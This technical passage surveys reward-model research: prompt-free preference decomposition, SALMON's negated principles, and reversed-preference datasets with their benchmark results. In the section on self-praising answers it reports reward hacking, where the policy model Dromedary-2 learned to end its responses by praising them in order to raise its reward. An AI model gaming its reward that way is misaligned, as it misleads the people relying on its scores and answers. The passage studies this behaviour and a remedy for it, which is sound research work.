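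The split needs another condition, because we could move any amount from f to d(x) without changing the total. Defining f as the average of m(x) over prompts would settle the split, but a few extreme margins can distort an average. In an example from Mao and colleagues, the model scores y₁ higher by 1,000,000 under one prompt in a thousand and y₂ higher by 1 under all the others. The average margin is about 999 in favour of y₁, although y₂ scores higher under 99.9% of prompts.

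They therefore work with preferences instead of raw margins. They turn each margin into a random label, with the Bradley-Terry formula giving the probability that y₁ wins, and set two conditions:

- The label from d(x) must contain no information about the model's preference averaged over prompts.
- The label from f must share as much information with that averaged preference as with the model's preference under the actual prompt.

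A useless split also meets these conditions. If d(x) is infinite for every pair, both labels are constant and contain no information at all. Mao and colleagues rule this out by also requiring the label from d(x) to have the highest possible entropy, meaning that it should be as uncertain as possible overall. They prove that f solves the problem if it satisfies

average over x of σ( m(x) − f ) = 1/2

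Once f is subtracted, the model gives each response an even chance on average, and any remaining preference must come from the particular prompt. The left-hand side falls as f rises, so binary search can find f. The search raises its guess if the average is above 1/2, lowers it if the average is below, and repeats. In the example with the extreme margins, f = −0.998, which correctly favours y₂. The search needs no second reward model, but it must score each pair under many prompts.

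The average should cover prompts that could plausibly have produced the two responses. Mao and colleagues draw prompts at random and weight each by the probability of the responses given that prompt. They compute the weights only once per dataset because the weights don't depend on the reward model. But the estimate depends on how one approximates the weights. A long answer about vaccines is far more probable after a question about vaccines than after one about car insurance, so with exact probabilities the original prompt could get nearly all the weight. Then f would be almost the whole margin and d(x) would be almost zero, even for a model that used the prompt well.

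### Training on pairs that the prompt-free part gets wrong

The training method uses f to decide which comparisons to learn from. Let y₁ be the preferred response, so that a large positive f means the model would pick the winner without knowing the prompt. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Sample a batch of comparisons and compute f for each by binary search.
2. Sort the values of f into a low and a high group with a standard clustering method, and note the boundary.
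3. Update a running average of this boundary, which serves as the threshold.
4. Train on the comparisons below the threshold with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
5. Return the others to the pool for a limited number of further chances.

The method always favours comparisons with a negative f, because the model's prompt-free preference contradicts the label. Training on them either teaches the model to use the prompt or weakens a bias. The method effectively lowers the agreement rate of the training data. However, it cannot distinguish real exceptions from labelling errors, which often produce a negative f too.

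Mao and colleagues first tested the method on a deliberately biased version of SHP, a dataset of Reddit comments, in which the longer response won 80% of the comparisons. With ordinary training, a billion-parameter model quickly learnt to prefer longer responses. Prioritising comparisons with a low f gave the model more pairs in which the shorter response won, and the prompt-free margins stayed closer to zero. The average RewardBench score rose from 50.6 to 55.8.

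In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues copied comparisons from SHP, swapped the winner and loser, and added a sentence to the prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever justified the new label. With ordinary training, the model developed a strong prompt-free preference for the responses that had originally lost, and its RewardBench average was 46.4, compared with 52.0 when trained without the altered copies. Prioritised training raised the average to 51.6. Mao and colleagues argue that the altered copies were easier to learn because length alone decided them, but the model also needed the added sentence to know whether to prefer the longer or shorter response. The experiment still shows that reversed pairs can displace other preferences if a crude rule is enough to predict their labels.

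The main experiments used ordinary preference data. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy in per cent over three runs. RRM is an earlier method that adds artificially mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

| Starting model | Training data | Ordinary training | RRM | Prioritised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 300,000 mixed comparisons | 72 | 77 | 82 |
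| Mistral 7B Instruct | 300,000 mixed comparisons | 66 | 70 | 75 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SHP | 63 | 67 | 72 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SHP | 55 | 58 | 64 |

For Llama 3 on the mixed data, accuracy rose from 67% to 81% on safety and from 78% to 89% on reasoning, but only from 93% to 96% on ordinary chat.

The SHP-trained reward models also helped produce better responses. When Llama 3 wrote 32 responses to each prompt and the reward model picked one, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 35.8% with ordinary training, 41.1% with RRM and 44.7% with prioritised training. Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on the responses that each reward model scored best and worst. The win rates, in the same order, were 30.5%, 39.5% and 40.6%, and the last two are too close to distinguish given the variation between runs.

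These are large gains, but over a weak baseline. The best score in the table, 82%, is slightly below the 83.6 that Dorka reported for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model on Llama 3 8B, so it is unclear how much the method would help a well-trained reward model. RewardBench also uses the right prompt for every pair, so higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the model uses the prompt more.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) takes a different approach to the same problem. It trains a decoder to recover the prompt's intent from the response, then uses the decoder to regularise the reward model's training.

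### From prompts to principles

The same measurement works for principles, although Mao and colleagues did not try it. Keep the prompt and both responses fixed, draw K principles at random, and compute the margin m(p) under each. The average estimates the principle-free part, and the standard deviation, or spread, measures how much the principle matters:

average = (1/K) Σ m(pₖ)

spread = √( (1/K) Σ ( m(pₖ) − average )² )

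If a model ignores the principle completely, the spread is zero for every pair. *DynaCF* (2026) uses a related measure, which records how far the margin moves, and whether the preference flips, after an edit to only the style of a response. A large change is a fault there, whereas a principle is supposed to move the margin.

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation for the two answers about vaccines. Answer A is better in general, and answer B is shorter. A positive margin favours A.

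| Principle | Correct winner | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Clarity | A | 2.2 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Sensible order | A | 2.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Use of an example | A | 2.3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Few words | B | 2.1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| **Average** | | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Spread** | | 0.09 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

Model 1 has collapsed. Its margin hardly changes, even though it gets four of the five comparisons right. Model 2 gets all five right and has a spread 24 times as large as Model 1's. Model 3 has the same five margins as Model 2 in a different order, so its average and spread are identical, yet it scores the muddled answer higher for clarity and the long one higher for brevity. Neither the spread nor the removal test reveals such errors.

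Both the spread and the average depend on the choice of principles. Without "few words", the spread of Model 2 drops to 0.74, because the remaining principles all favour A. The average is positive partly because four of the five principles favour A, so a positive average alone is not a sign of bias. A set with as many principles for B as for A would give a fairer estimate of the model's own leaning. The plain average is also sensitive to the one large negative margin. It gives 1.6 for Model 2, while the binary search of Mao and colleagues gives 2.07.

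Two models' spreads are only comparable if their scores are on the same scale, since doubling every score doubles the spread. Dividing each model's spread by the typical size of its margins corrects for this. The spread across rewordings of one principle can serve as a control, as in the LatentGRM test.

The training method could also work for principles. In the vaccine data, it would prioritize the comparison whose principle favors few words, because that comparison's label contradicts the preference for A when no principle is given.

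### A random prompt makes both responses irrelevant

Suppose a reward model compares two answers to "How does a vaccine work?", one more accurate and the other shorter. If the prompt changes to a request for a poem about autumn, both answers are useless and neither is clearly better, so a model that still prefers the accurate one has not obviously made a mistake. If the principle changes from accuracy to brevity instead, both answers still address the question but the shorter one should now win, so an unchanged preference is an error. QRM's stable margins when the prompt changes are therefore weaker evidence of a fault than stable margins would be when the principle changes.

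A wrong prompt can also disturb a reward model's scores in ways that a missing one does not. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama model write eight solutions to each of a set of maths problems and used a reward model to choose one. The chosen solution was right 35.2% of the time when the reward model was given the correct question, 32.2% when it was given no question, and 24.0% when it was given a question from another problem. The Llama model alone scored 24.8%, so replacing the question removed the whole benefit of the reward model, while deleting it lowered accuracy by three points. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models depend little on the question, but the result with the wrong question shows that the question affected the ranking a great deal. Margins under random prompts therefore partly reflect a mismatch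 with the wrong question, and are not a clean measure of the model's preferences without a prompt.

Some prompt swaps keep the responses relevant, which makes them closer to a change of principle. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four responses in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one, so the right choice changes with the prompt. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses in the same order for every prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scores 70.0% on average, so it clearly uses the prompt but still makes many mistakes.

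In other cases, the preference should stay the same. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used that Skywork model to score the same responses under prompts that differed only in demographic details. Responses written for the "white" version of a prompt scored 0.331 higher under that version than under the "black" one, while responses written for the "black" version scored only 0.153 higher under the "white" one. When the model compares responses to the same prompt, the part of the increase that both share cancels out, but the remaining 0.178 shifts the margin towards responses written for the version of the prompt in use.

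Random principles can be irrelevant too. A rule about code comments has no bearing on an answer about vaccines, so it is sensible for a reward model to score that answer on general quality instead. The principles used to measure the spread should therefore be able to apply to the prompt.

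## SALMON: training with negated principles

The method of Mao and colleagues needs comparisons whose labels contradict the model's general preference, and a dataset may contain few of them. In October 2023, Sun and colleagues found a way to make more. They rewrote some principles to ask for the opposite, or for bad behaviour, and flipped the labels to match, so the response that looks worse can be the preferred one.

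SALMON is designed to turn a base language model into an assistant with very little human labelling. It used six human-written example conversations and 31 human-written principles to train Meta's LLaMA-2-70b into an assistant called Dromedary-2. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades chat answers out of 10, Dromedary-2 scored 7.4, compared with 6.9 for Meta's own assistant, LLaMA-2-Chat-70b, and 9.0 for GPT-4. All these models are long obsolete, but negating principles is still one of the simplest ways to make a reward model's training labels depend on the principle.

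### From ten principles to one label

Sun and colleagues started with ten principles, with names such as Concise, Ethical and Specific. They produced the training data as follows:

1. The policy model, which is the assistant that reinforcement learning will later improve, writes two responses to a prompt. The 9,800 prompts are opening messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations.
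2. The same model reads both responses, labelled A and B, and one principle, and picks the better response. Its log probability for A minus its log probability for B is the preference score.
3. The model repeats the judgement with the two responses in the opposite order, and the two scores are averaged.
4. Steps 2 and 3 are repeated for each of the other principles.
5. A random subset of the principles goes into the training example, and some of these are replaced with their negated versions.
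6. The principle with the largest score gap, in either direction, decides the label. If that principle is negated, its gap changes sign first.
7. The reward model learns to give the winner a higher score when its input contains the prompt, the response and the chosen principles.

The averaging in step 3 removes a constant preference for whichever response comes first. If the model's real preference for a response is d and being listed first adds β, the score is d + β in one order and d − β in the other, so the average is d.

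Before training the reward model on principles, Sun and colleagues trained it on 320,000 ordinary comparisons without them. Half came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, and half from the Reddit dataset SHP. This was meant to help the model generalise and make it harder to exploit. It also meant that the model had already learned a lot about generic quality before it saw any principles, from about 33 ordinary comparisons for every prompt in the principle data.

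### A worked example

Sun and colleagues illustrate the labelling with three principles. They give each response its own score, although the procedure needs only the difference between the two scores.

| Principle | Response A | Response B | Gap in favour of A | Gap with Ethical negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Ethical | 3 | 5 | −2 | +2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

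The Ethical principle has the largest gap, so it determines the label. Because it is negated, A wins by 2 points. Otherwise, B would have won by the same margin, even though A is better on the other two principles.

Other ways of combining the scores would make the label less sensitive to the negation. A majority vote would choose A in both cases. Adding up the gaps would put A ahead by 4 points with the negation and produce a tie without it. When a single principle decides the label, negating that principle always reverses the label.

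The drawback is that the reward model's prompt doesn't identify which principle determined the label. It lists all three and requires a good response to "meet all of the above criteria". If Ethical is not negated, neither response is better on every principle, yet the label is B. To predict that label, the model has to identify the principle on which the two responses differ most.

The negated principle is also hard to read because it contains a double negative. The assistant is supposed to "avoid producing content that is free from offensive, discriminatory, or harmful material". If a model ignores "avoid", its reading of the principle will be the opposite of what the label rewards.

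### How negation changes the incentive to read

In the vaccine example, a model could be right 90% of the time by always choosing the better answer. Suppose each example contains one principle, and half of the principles are negated, with their labels flipped. Always choosing the better answer is then right half the time, so a model that ignores the principle can do no better than chance. If only a quarter are negated, it can still be right 70% of the time.

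Negation also reduces the effect of an initial preference for quality. In the toy model from the first section, that preference weakened the push towards using the principle, but at an agreement rate of 0.5 the push keeps its full strength however strong the preference is. The 320,000 ordinary comparisons are therefore less of an obstacle than they would be if none of the principles were negated.

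However, SALMON's negated principles may not require a model to learn what each principle means. The positive version of Concise asks for a response that addresses the task efficiently and conveys the necessary information succinctly. Its natural opposite would ask for a long-winded response, but the negated version asks for one that avoids dealing with the task or answering the question. Such a response is bad whatever its length. If the other negated principles also describe bad answers, a model can do well just by learning when to prefer the worse response.

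The following table compares this shortcut with the alternatives when half the principles are negated and, before negation, 90% favour the better answer.

| What the model uses | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The responses only | 50% | 0.693 nats |
| The responses and whether the principle is negated | 90% | 0.325 nats |
| The responses and the full principle | 100% | 0 nats |

Detecting negation lowers the loss by 0.368 nats, and reading the rest of the principle lowers it by another 0.325, exactly as much as reading the principle did without negated principles in the training data. Adding negated principles therefore creates a strong incentive to detect negation, but no additional incentive to learn which principle is given.

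Mixing several principles in one example makes the shortcut less useful. Suppose each example has three principles, each negated with probability one half and each equally likely to decide the label. If a model assumes the deciding principle is negated whenever most of the three are, it will be right 75% of the time, and its accuracy at predicting the label falls from 90% to 70%. To do better, it has to work out which principle decides the label, and that requires knowing what the principles mean.

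Letting the largest gap decide partly undoes this benefit. Suppose response A is better by 1 point in general, and each principle raises or lowers this gap by 1.5 points with equal probability. Each principle then favours either A by 2.5 points or B by 0.5 points, so a principle drawn at random favours A half the time. But if the largest of three gaps decides, B wins only when all three principles favour it, which happens one time in eight. The rule therefore tends to select principles that agree with generic quality, so when the deciding principle is negated, the generically worse response becomes a better guess. However, the rule probably also reduces label noise, because the judge's largest gaps are likely to be its most reliable.

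Another problem is that the label for a negated principle comes from reversing the score for the positive version, so the judge never evaluates the responses against the negated text. In the vaccine example, the judge might prefer the short answer B under Concise, which would make A the label under negated Concise. But under the negated text, the response should avoid the question, and A answers it more fully than B. A model that applied the text correctly would choose B and be marked wrong, as would a model that simply picked the lower-quality response.

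In SALMON, both responses in a comparison come with the same principles, so anything the reward model adds to a score based on the principles alone cancels out of the margin between the two scores. By contrast, Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers that predicted a judge's pass-or-fail verdicts better than chance when given only the text of a rubric item.

### Swapping helpful and harmless principles

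Sun and colleagues tested their reward model on human comparisons from Anthropic, with separate sets for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a swap test, because they changed the principles and kept the responses and labels fixed. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its first row shows the model after training on the 320,000 ordinary comparisons.

| Reward model and principles | Anthropic Helpful | Anthropic Harmless |
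|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only, no principles | 71.8 | 70.3 |
| SALMON, helpful principles | 72.1 | 64.1 |
| SALMON, harmless principles | 59.2 | 71.2 |

The model clearly responds to the principles. Replacing the helpful principles with harmless ones lowers its accuracy on Helpful by 12.9 points and raises it on Harmless by 7.1. At least 12.9% of its preferences on Helpful must have changed, and possibly many more, because accuracy shows only the difference between changes from right to wrong and changes from wrong to right.

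Principles that matched the test improved on the model without principles by only 0.3 and 0.9 points. That model had already trained on the same kind of Anthropic comparisons, and the user's prompt often reveals which standard applies. A request for help with a crime calls for a harmless answer even if no principle mentions harm. As with Preference Bench, a model can therefore do well without using the principle. Only the results with mismatched principles show that SALMON's reward model used it.

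It is less clear how far accuracy should fall when the principles don't match the test. Helpfulness and harmlessness are not opposites, and most pairs of answers to a cooking question are equally harmless. There are no labels for which answer should win under the harmless principles, so some of the drop to 59.2% may have happened because irrelevant text disturbed the model. Some principles also overlap. The helpful set that Sun and colleagues used to train assistants included a principle against offensive or harmful content, which may explain why accuracy on Harmless stayed as high as 64.1%.

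### Answers that praise themselves

A third test concerns reward hacking, in which a policy model learns to raise its score without improving its answers. While training Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues noticed that it had started to end its responses by praising those responses. With an ordinary reward model, the usual remedy is to collect new human comparisons of the policy model's latest responses, as Meta did weekly for LLaMA-2-Chat. Sun and colleagues instead added a principle against the assistant commenting on its own answers.

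On comparisons designed around self-praise, the reward model was right only 17.3% of the time with the helpful principles and 89.8% of the time with the principle against self-comment. The responses and the model's weights stayed the same, but at least 72.5% of its preferences must have changed.

The model without principles scored 56.3% on the same test, well above this low starting point, so training with principles made the model much easier to fool, at least when it was given the helpful ones. This may be because self-praise often names the qualities that principles describe. If a response ends by calling itself accurate and comprehensive, a reward model that has learnt to look for those qualities may take the claim as evidence of them.

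### Did the model only learn to invert quality?

The jump from 17.3% to 89.8% isn't enough by itself to answer this question. If the reward model treated the ban on self-comment as a signal to reverse all its preferences, its accuracy on self-praise would rise from 17.3% to 82.7%, close to the actual result.

Accuracy on the Helpful comparisons under the same principle is much more informative:

| Test | Helpful principles | If the model reversed every preference | With the principle against self-comment |
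|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praising answers | 17.3% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.1% | 27.9% | 69.8% |

A model that reversed every preference would have been right on only 27.9% of the Helpful comparisons, but the reward model scored 69.8%. It penalised self-praise but otherwise still preferred helpful answers. This is strong evidence that it used the content of the prohibition, not just the fact that the principle prohibited something. The principle was not among the ten used in training, so the model had not memorised it.

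The swap between helpful and harmless principles also suggests that the model responds to more than whether a principle is negated. Accuracy fell on Helpful and rose on Harmless. Both sets of principles ask for good behaviour, so a model that detected only negation should have scored about the same with either. Both sets also contain some prohibitions, but if the model had treated one set as more negative and inverted some of its preferences as a result, accuracy would have moved in the same direction on both tests.

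These results rule out the crudest version of the shortcut, but they do not show that the model can tell similar principles apart. Helpfulness and harmlessness are broad topics, and a model could learn to favour cautious answers whenever the principles mention harm. The ban on self-comment targets a conspicuous phrase at the end of a response. A model could learn both and still reward general quality in the same way whether the principle is Concise, Methodical or Specific.

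Testing that would require pairs in which one response is more concise and the other more methodical, scored under each principle in turn. Both principles ask for something good, so the model could not succeed by inverting its judgement of quality. Sun and colleagues did not report such a test. They also did not report accuracy under the negated training principles, which would have shown how well the model had learnt to follow them.

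### Effects on the trained assistants

If the reward model follows its principles, assistants trained with different principles should behave differently. Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-70b for 20 to 50 steps with each set of principles and tested the resulting assistants on HHH Eval, a set of multiple-choice questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The assistant trained with helpful principles chose correctly on 92% of the helpfulness questions and 88% of the harmlessness questions. The one trained with harmless principles scored 86% on helpfulness and 93% on harmlessness. These differences are in the expected direction, but each category has only about 60 questions, so each difference amounts to about three questions.

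The SALMON paper also shows responses that the reward model selected from 64 candidates under each set of principles. One prompt asked for a hacking forum on the dark web. Under the helpful principles, the selected response warned against illegal activity and suggested websites for learning about cybersecurity. The harmless principles led to a brief refusal, and the honest principles led to a response explaining that the assistant could not access the dark web. These choices fit the principles well, but they are weaker evidence than the results on self-praise because even a small change in scores can produce a different winner among 64 candidates.

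In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used only the principles unrelated to safety, to try to make LLaMA-2-Chat refuse fewer harmless requests. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 6.88 to 6.95. They present this as a success, but MT-Bench measures general chat quality and does not count refusals, so the higher score is weak evidence that the principles had the intended effect.

Dromedary-2's scores are even less direct evidence, because principles were not the only source of reward. Sun and colleagues found that their judge sometimes failed to recognise the more helpful response, so they added a bonus for answering in the user's language and another for length. On general questions, the length bonus was 5 × (response length in tokens / 1,024), so an extra 512 tokens added 2.5 points. If the reward model's scores entered the total without rescaling, this would outweigh a margin of 2.2,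 which corresponds to 90% confidence that the shorter response is better. They included Concise among the principles used to train the reward model, but left it out of the 14 used to train Dromedary-2.

### The missing comparison

Sun and colleagues write that negated principles helped the reward model understand prohibitions, but they don't report a model trained on principles without the negated ones. The closest baseline was trained only on ordinary comparisons. It had none of the principle training, so comparing it with the final model can't isolate the effect of negation.

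Parts of the method other than the negated principles could explain the results. The ten positive principles already conflict at times, since a comprehensive answer is rarely the most concise one, and training on these conflicts rewards the model for using the principle it is given. The base language model may also have had some ability to follow written instructions. Mistral RM and LatentGRM both responded to criteria without training on negated ones.

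A useful experiment would train three reward models from the same pretrained version, on the same prompts and responses. The first would train on positive principles only. The second would add Sun and colleagues' negated principles, and the third would instead add natural opposites, such as a request for a long-winded answer in place of Concise. If the second model followed negated principles better than the first but was no better at distinguishing Concise from Methodical, it would have learned from negation mainly when to reverse its ranking of responses by quality. The third model would show whether this depends on the wording. Natural opposites are closer to reversed pairs, in which two ordinary principles favour different responses and neither asks for a bad one.

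The wording of the negated principles may matter even for current models, which still make many mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), recent language models repeated their original answer 37% to 71% of the time when a question was negated. Asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, for example, a model might still answer "Madrid". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models were almost perfect on positive prompts, but all were significantly less accurate on negated ones, even though their internal activity changed in response to the negation.

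Those tests use factual questions, and a reward model trained directly on negated principles may do better. Yoon and colleagues reduced the errors with a training objective that requires a larger shift in preference when the model was more confident in its original answer. An analogous objective for reward models would require the largest change in margin on pairs where one response looks much better, because generic quality is hardest to override there. Plainer wording would be an easier first step. "Prefer the response that contains offensive material" means the same as the double negative in SALMON's example but contains no negation for the model to process.

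## Preference reversals: data in which the responses alone predict nothing

Some of SALMON's negated principles ask for bad answers, so a reward model can predict some labels just by detecting the negation and choosing the worse response. Pitis and colleagues removed this shortcut in Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), the dataset that supplied the reversed pairs for their test of Prometheus 2. Each item has one prompt, two good responses and two reasonable criteria, and each criterion favours a different response.

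The idea goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgement "basic" if it should hold in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis and colleagues argue that many preference labels, perhaps most, are not basic in this sense. The better answer to a medical question, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor.

### One essay, two criteria

In the printed example, the prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Response A covers vitamin C, manganese and fibre, and traces the topping to Canada in the 1960s. Response B covers sales, menus and supply chains. A should win if the criterion is to include verified nutritional facts and historical data, but B should win if the criterion is to consider the economic impact on the food industry.

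Each item also has a second form, in which a short scenario replaces each criterion. In one scenario, a student is writing the essay for a nutrition class, and in the other, a student is preparing for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the dataset with instructions not to state the criterion in the scenario, but these two nearly state it. The first mentions "credible nutritional information and historical context".

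Both responses are single paragraphs that end by announcing what the essay will cover, rather than five-paragraph essays. The label is still right because they share this flaw, but "good response" here only means one that passed GPT-4's own check.

### How the dataset was filtered

Pitis and colleagues built the dataset in five steps:

1. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and dropped those with one correct answer. About 42,000 remained.
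2. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose from six categories of criterion, such as "Scientific Rigor" or "Humor and Entertainment Value". It wrote two specific criteria and a response to suit each. The full list had 40 categories.
3. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each item against five requirements. Each response had to win clearly under its own criterion, both had to be of high quality, and a fair number of people had to be likely to adopt each criterion. The instructions warned that the generator "usually generates invalid proposals" and told the checker to reject doubtful cases. About 32,000 items passed.
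4. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a scenario for each criterion and checked those too.
5. If either half of an item failed, Pitis and colleagues removed the whole item.

This left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing, just over a quarter of the number of prompts at the start.

In step 2, the two criteria had to be orthogonal, meaning that they concern different qualities and are not opposites. A criterion about conciseness could be paired with one about accuracy, but not with one about detail. The instructions also ruled out superficial criteria such as the level of detail. With opposites, a model could learn to measure one feature, such as length, and use the criterion only to decide whether more or less of it is better. Roughly this happened when Mao and colleagues added requests for the longest or shortest response to their training data. Orthogonal criteria require the model to assess two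 different features and work out which one counts.

In blind checks of 100 random items in each form, Pitis and colleagues agreed with 97% of the criterion labels and 95% of the scenario labels. With samples this small, the true rates could be as low as about 94% and 91%.

### Why the agreement rate is one half

A model that ignores the criterion prefers the same essay under both criteria. If it prefers the nutritional essay, it is right under the first criterion and wrong under the second, and preferring the economic essay reverses this. It gets exactly one of the two comparisons right for this and every other item, so its agreement rate is one half by construction, regardless of which response is better in general.

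Reading the principle can therefore reduce the loss by the full 0.693 nats. As in SALMON, the principle alone doesn't predict the label either, because its effect on the two scores cancels out. Only the match between a principle and a response can predict the label.

Without a criterion, the models that Pitis and colleagues tested scored close to 0.500, but not exactly. A model that scores each response separately would get exactly 0.500 if both criteria for every pair counted, so the researchers presumably tested one criterion per pair. With 1,000 comparisons, chance alone would then move the score by about 0.016 either way.

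In RPR, each prompt and pair of responses comes with one criterion that favors each response, so a model can't predict the label from the prompt and responses alone. Balancing the labels over the whole dataset would not ensure this. For example, concise responses could win half of all comparisons by winning every one about code and losing every one about history, and a model could then predict every label without the criterion.

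Researchers in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images, had already used the same solution. In *Yin and Yang* (2015), each yes-or-no question comes with two artificial scenes, one for each answer, so a model that uses only the question does no better than chance. Goyal, Khot and colleagues extended this to photographs and other kinds of question in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). In the dataset they started from, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time.

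Goyal and colleagues showed workers a question, an image and 24 similar images, and asked them to pick a similar image for which the question still applied but had a different answer. A question-only model has to get one image in each pair wrong. They explain that answers need to be balanced for each question because the answer to "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, while the answer to "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. Equal totals of "yes" and "no" across all questions would leave both patterns in place.

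The balance was imperfect, since workers found no suitable image for 22% of questions, and about 9% of the new images had the same answer as the old one. Still, the best model's accuracy fell from 60.4% on the original data to 54.2% on the balanced data. Retraining it on a balanced set of about the original size raised this to 56.1%, while a question-only model stayed at about 41%. So the retrained model had learnt to use the image slightly better, but balancing alone did not fix the problem. For RPR, GPT-4 could write both responses to order, so there was no need to find a suitable counterpart among existing examples.

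### A principle for generic quality

Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral RM, the 7-billion-parameter ordinary reward model from their earlier tests, and called the result Mistral CARM, for "context-aware reward model". It took one pass through 33,667 comparisons, about eight hours on a single GPU. The training mixture had three parts:

- 10,167 comparisons with a criterion, using one of the two criteria from each RPR pair, drawn at random
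- 10,167 comparisons with a scenario, drawn in the same way
- 13,333 ordinary comparisons from UltraFeedback

Although the dataset consists of reversed pairs, the model never trained on both criteria for the same two responses. If the two draws were independent, about half the pairs appeared once with each winner, and the rest appeared twice with the same winner. The first label would not help the model predict the second, so the random draw alone makes the responses uninformative.

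The UltraFeedback comparisons come without a criterion, so Pitis and colleagues gave each one a general context, drawn at random from a list of 16. Some of these contexts describe a good answer in broad terms, and one is just "Overall quality". Others are placeholders, such as "[Omitted]", "N/A" and "No context provided."

These contexts make overall quality one of the principles. The model learns to score by overall quality when the context is general or missing, and by a specific criterion when the context states one. If Pitis and colleagues had instead attached random specific criteria to the ordinary data, the better response would usually have been preferred whatever the criterion was, and the model would have learned to ignore criteria.

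The whole mixture has an agreement rate of about 0.70, assuming that every UltraFeedback label follows generic quality. Even if a blind model can tell from the responses which dataset a comparison came from, it can only guess on the 60% from RPR, so reading the principle lowers the loss by up to 0.42 nats per comparison. In the vaccine example, the reduction was 0.325 nats.

Learning to follow criteria did not noticeably damage the model's judgement of general quality. Without context, its accuracy rose from 0.818 to 0.838 on RewardBench and fell from 0.776 to 0.772 on Chatbot Arena. The general contexts may have prevented damage, but their effect is unknown because every mixture with reversals also included UltraFeedback.

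### How the fine-tuned model compares with its base

The table shows accuracy with the criterion or other context supplied. As before, lower is better under the negative criterion, and the target under the nonsense criterion is 0.50.

| Test | Mistral RM | Mistral CARM |
|---|---|---|
| RPR, criteria | 0.867 | 0.985 |
| RPR, scenarios | 0.749 | 0.962 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 0.679 | 0.787 |
| Preference Bench | 0.915 | 0.919 |
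| Negative criterion, Preference Bench | 0.505 | 0.293 |
| Negative criterion, Chatbot Arena | 0.648 | 0.518 |
| Nonsense criterion, Preference Bench | 0.808 | 0.542 |
| Nonsense criterion, Chatbot Arena | 0.667 | 0.535 |

Fine-tuning cut the error rate from 13.3% to 1.5% on criteria and from 25.1% to 3.8% on scenarios. The model now agrees with GPT-4's labels slightly more often than the human check did, so this test has almost no room for improvement. But the test items came from the same GPT-4 prompts and filters as the training items, so the two RPR scores mainly show that the model learnt its training task.

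Multifaceted Bench is better evidence. The model had not trained on its contexts, which are system prompts from a different research group, yet accuracy rose by 11 points. Accuracy on Preference Bench hardly changed, as expected for a test on which the criterion makes so little difference.

The negative criterion tests something absent from RPR, where both responses in a pair are good and no criterion favors a poor one. By the formula used for Prometheus 2, the share of preferences that flipped rose from 49% to 75% on Preference Bench and from 23% to 47% on Chatbot Arena. Because human votes are noisy, a model that reversed every one of its usual preferences would still score 0.228 on Arena. The fine-tuned model scored 0.518, close to the score for random choice, which means it still keeps about half of its usual preferences on these ordinary chats. Training on UltraFeedback may have contributed,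 since the better response won under every context in those 13,333 comparisons.

Pitis and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo write profiles of five imaginary users and label the RPR test set as each user would. Any two of the chosen users agreed on less than 80% of the pairs. Swapping one user's profile for another's tests whether a reward model uses the profile, because each user's preferred response is known. Mistral CARM averaged 0.803 with the profiles, compared with 0.707 for Mistral RM.

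The third user likes stories, metaphors and philosophical questions. Mistral CARM agreed with only 31.3% of this user's labels without the profile and 81.5% with it. Its default preferences were usually the opposite of this user's, and the one-paragraph profile reversed many of them. However, GPT-4 wrote both the profiles and the labels, so real users may be harder to describe.

A profile can also come from a user's past choices. When GPT-4 wrote one from 32 comparisons, the average was 0.762, and with two comparisons it was 0.637, against 0.528 with no profile. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model given the comparisons directly largely disregarded which response had won. They address this by using the comparisons to update a small set of weights for each user. Turning the choices into words may also avoid the problem.

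### When the principle is a guess

A reward model that follows its principle can also follow a wrong one. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two sources of error. Let c be the criterion that the user really has in mind and ĉ the one that the model receives. Write m for the true margin between two responses and m̂ for the model's. Then

|m(c) − m̂(ĉ)| ≤ |m(c) − m̂(c)| + |m̂(c) − m̂(ĉ)|

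The first term on the right is the model's error when it has the right criterion. The second is how far its margin moves when the guess replaces the right criterion. For a completely collapsed model, the second term is zero because changing the criterion doesn't change the margin, so all the error is in the first. Training on reversals should shrink the first term, but it can increase the second.

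One test used 1,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons, which have human votes but no stated criteria. GPT-4 first generated a likely criterion from the prompt and the two responses. It then generated a second criterion after being given the user's preferred response.

| Criterion for Chatbot Arena | Mistral RM | Mistral CARM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.776 | 0.772 |
| Guessed without the vote | 0.793 | 0.781 |
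| Written with knowledge of the vote | 0.859 | 0.909 |

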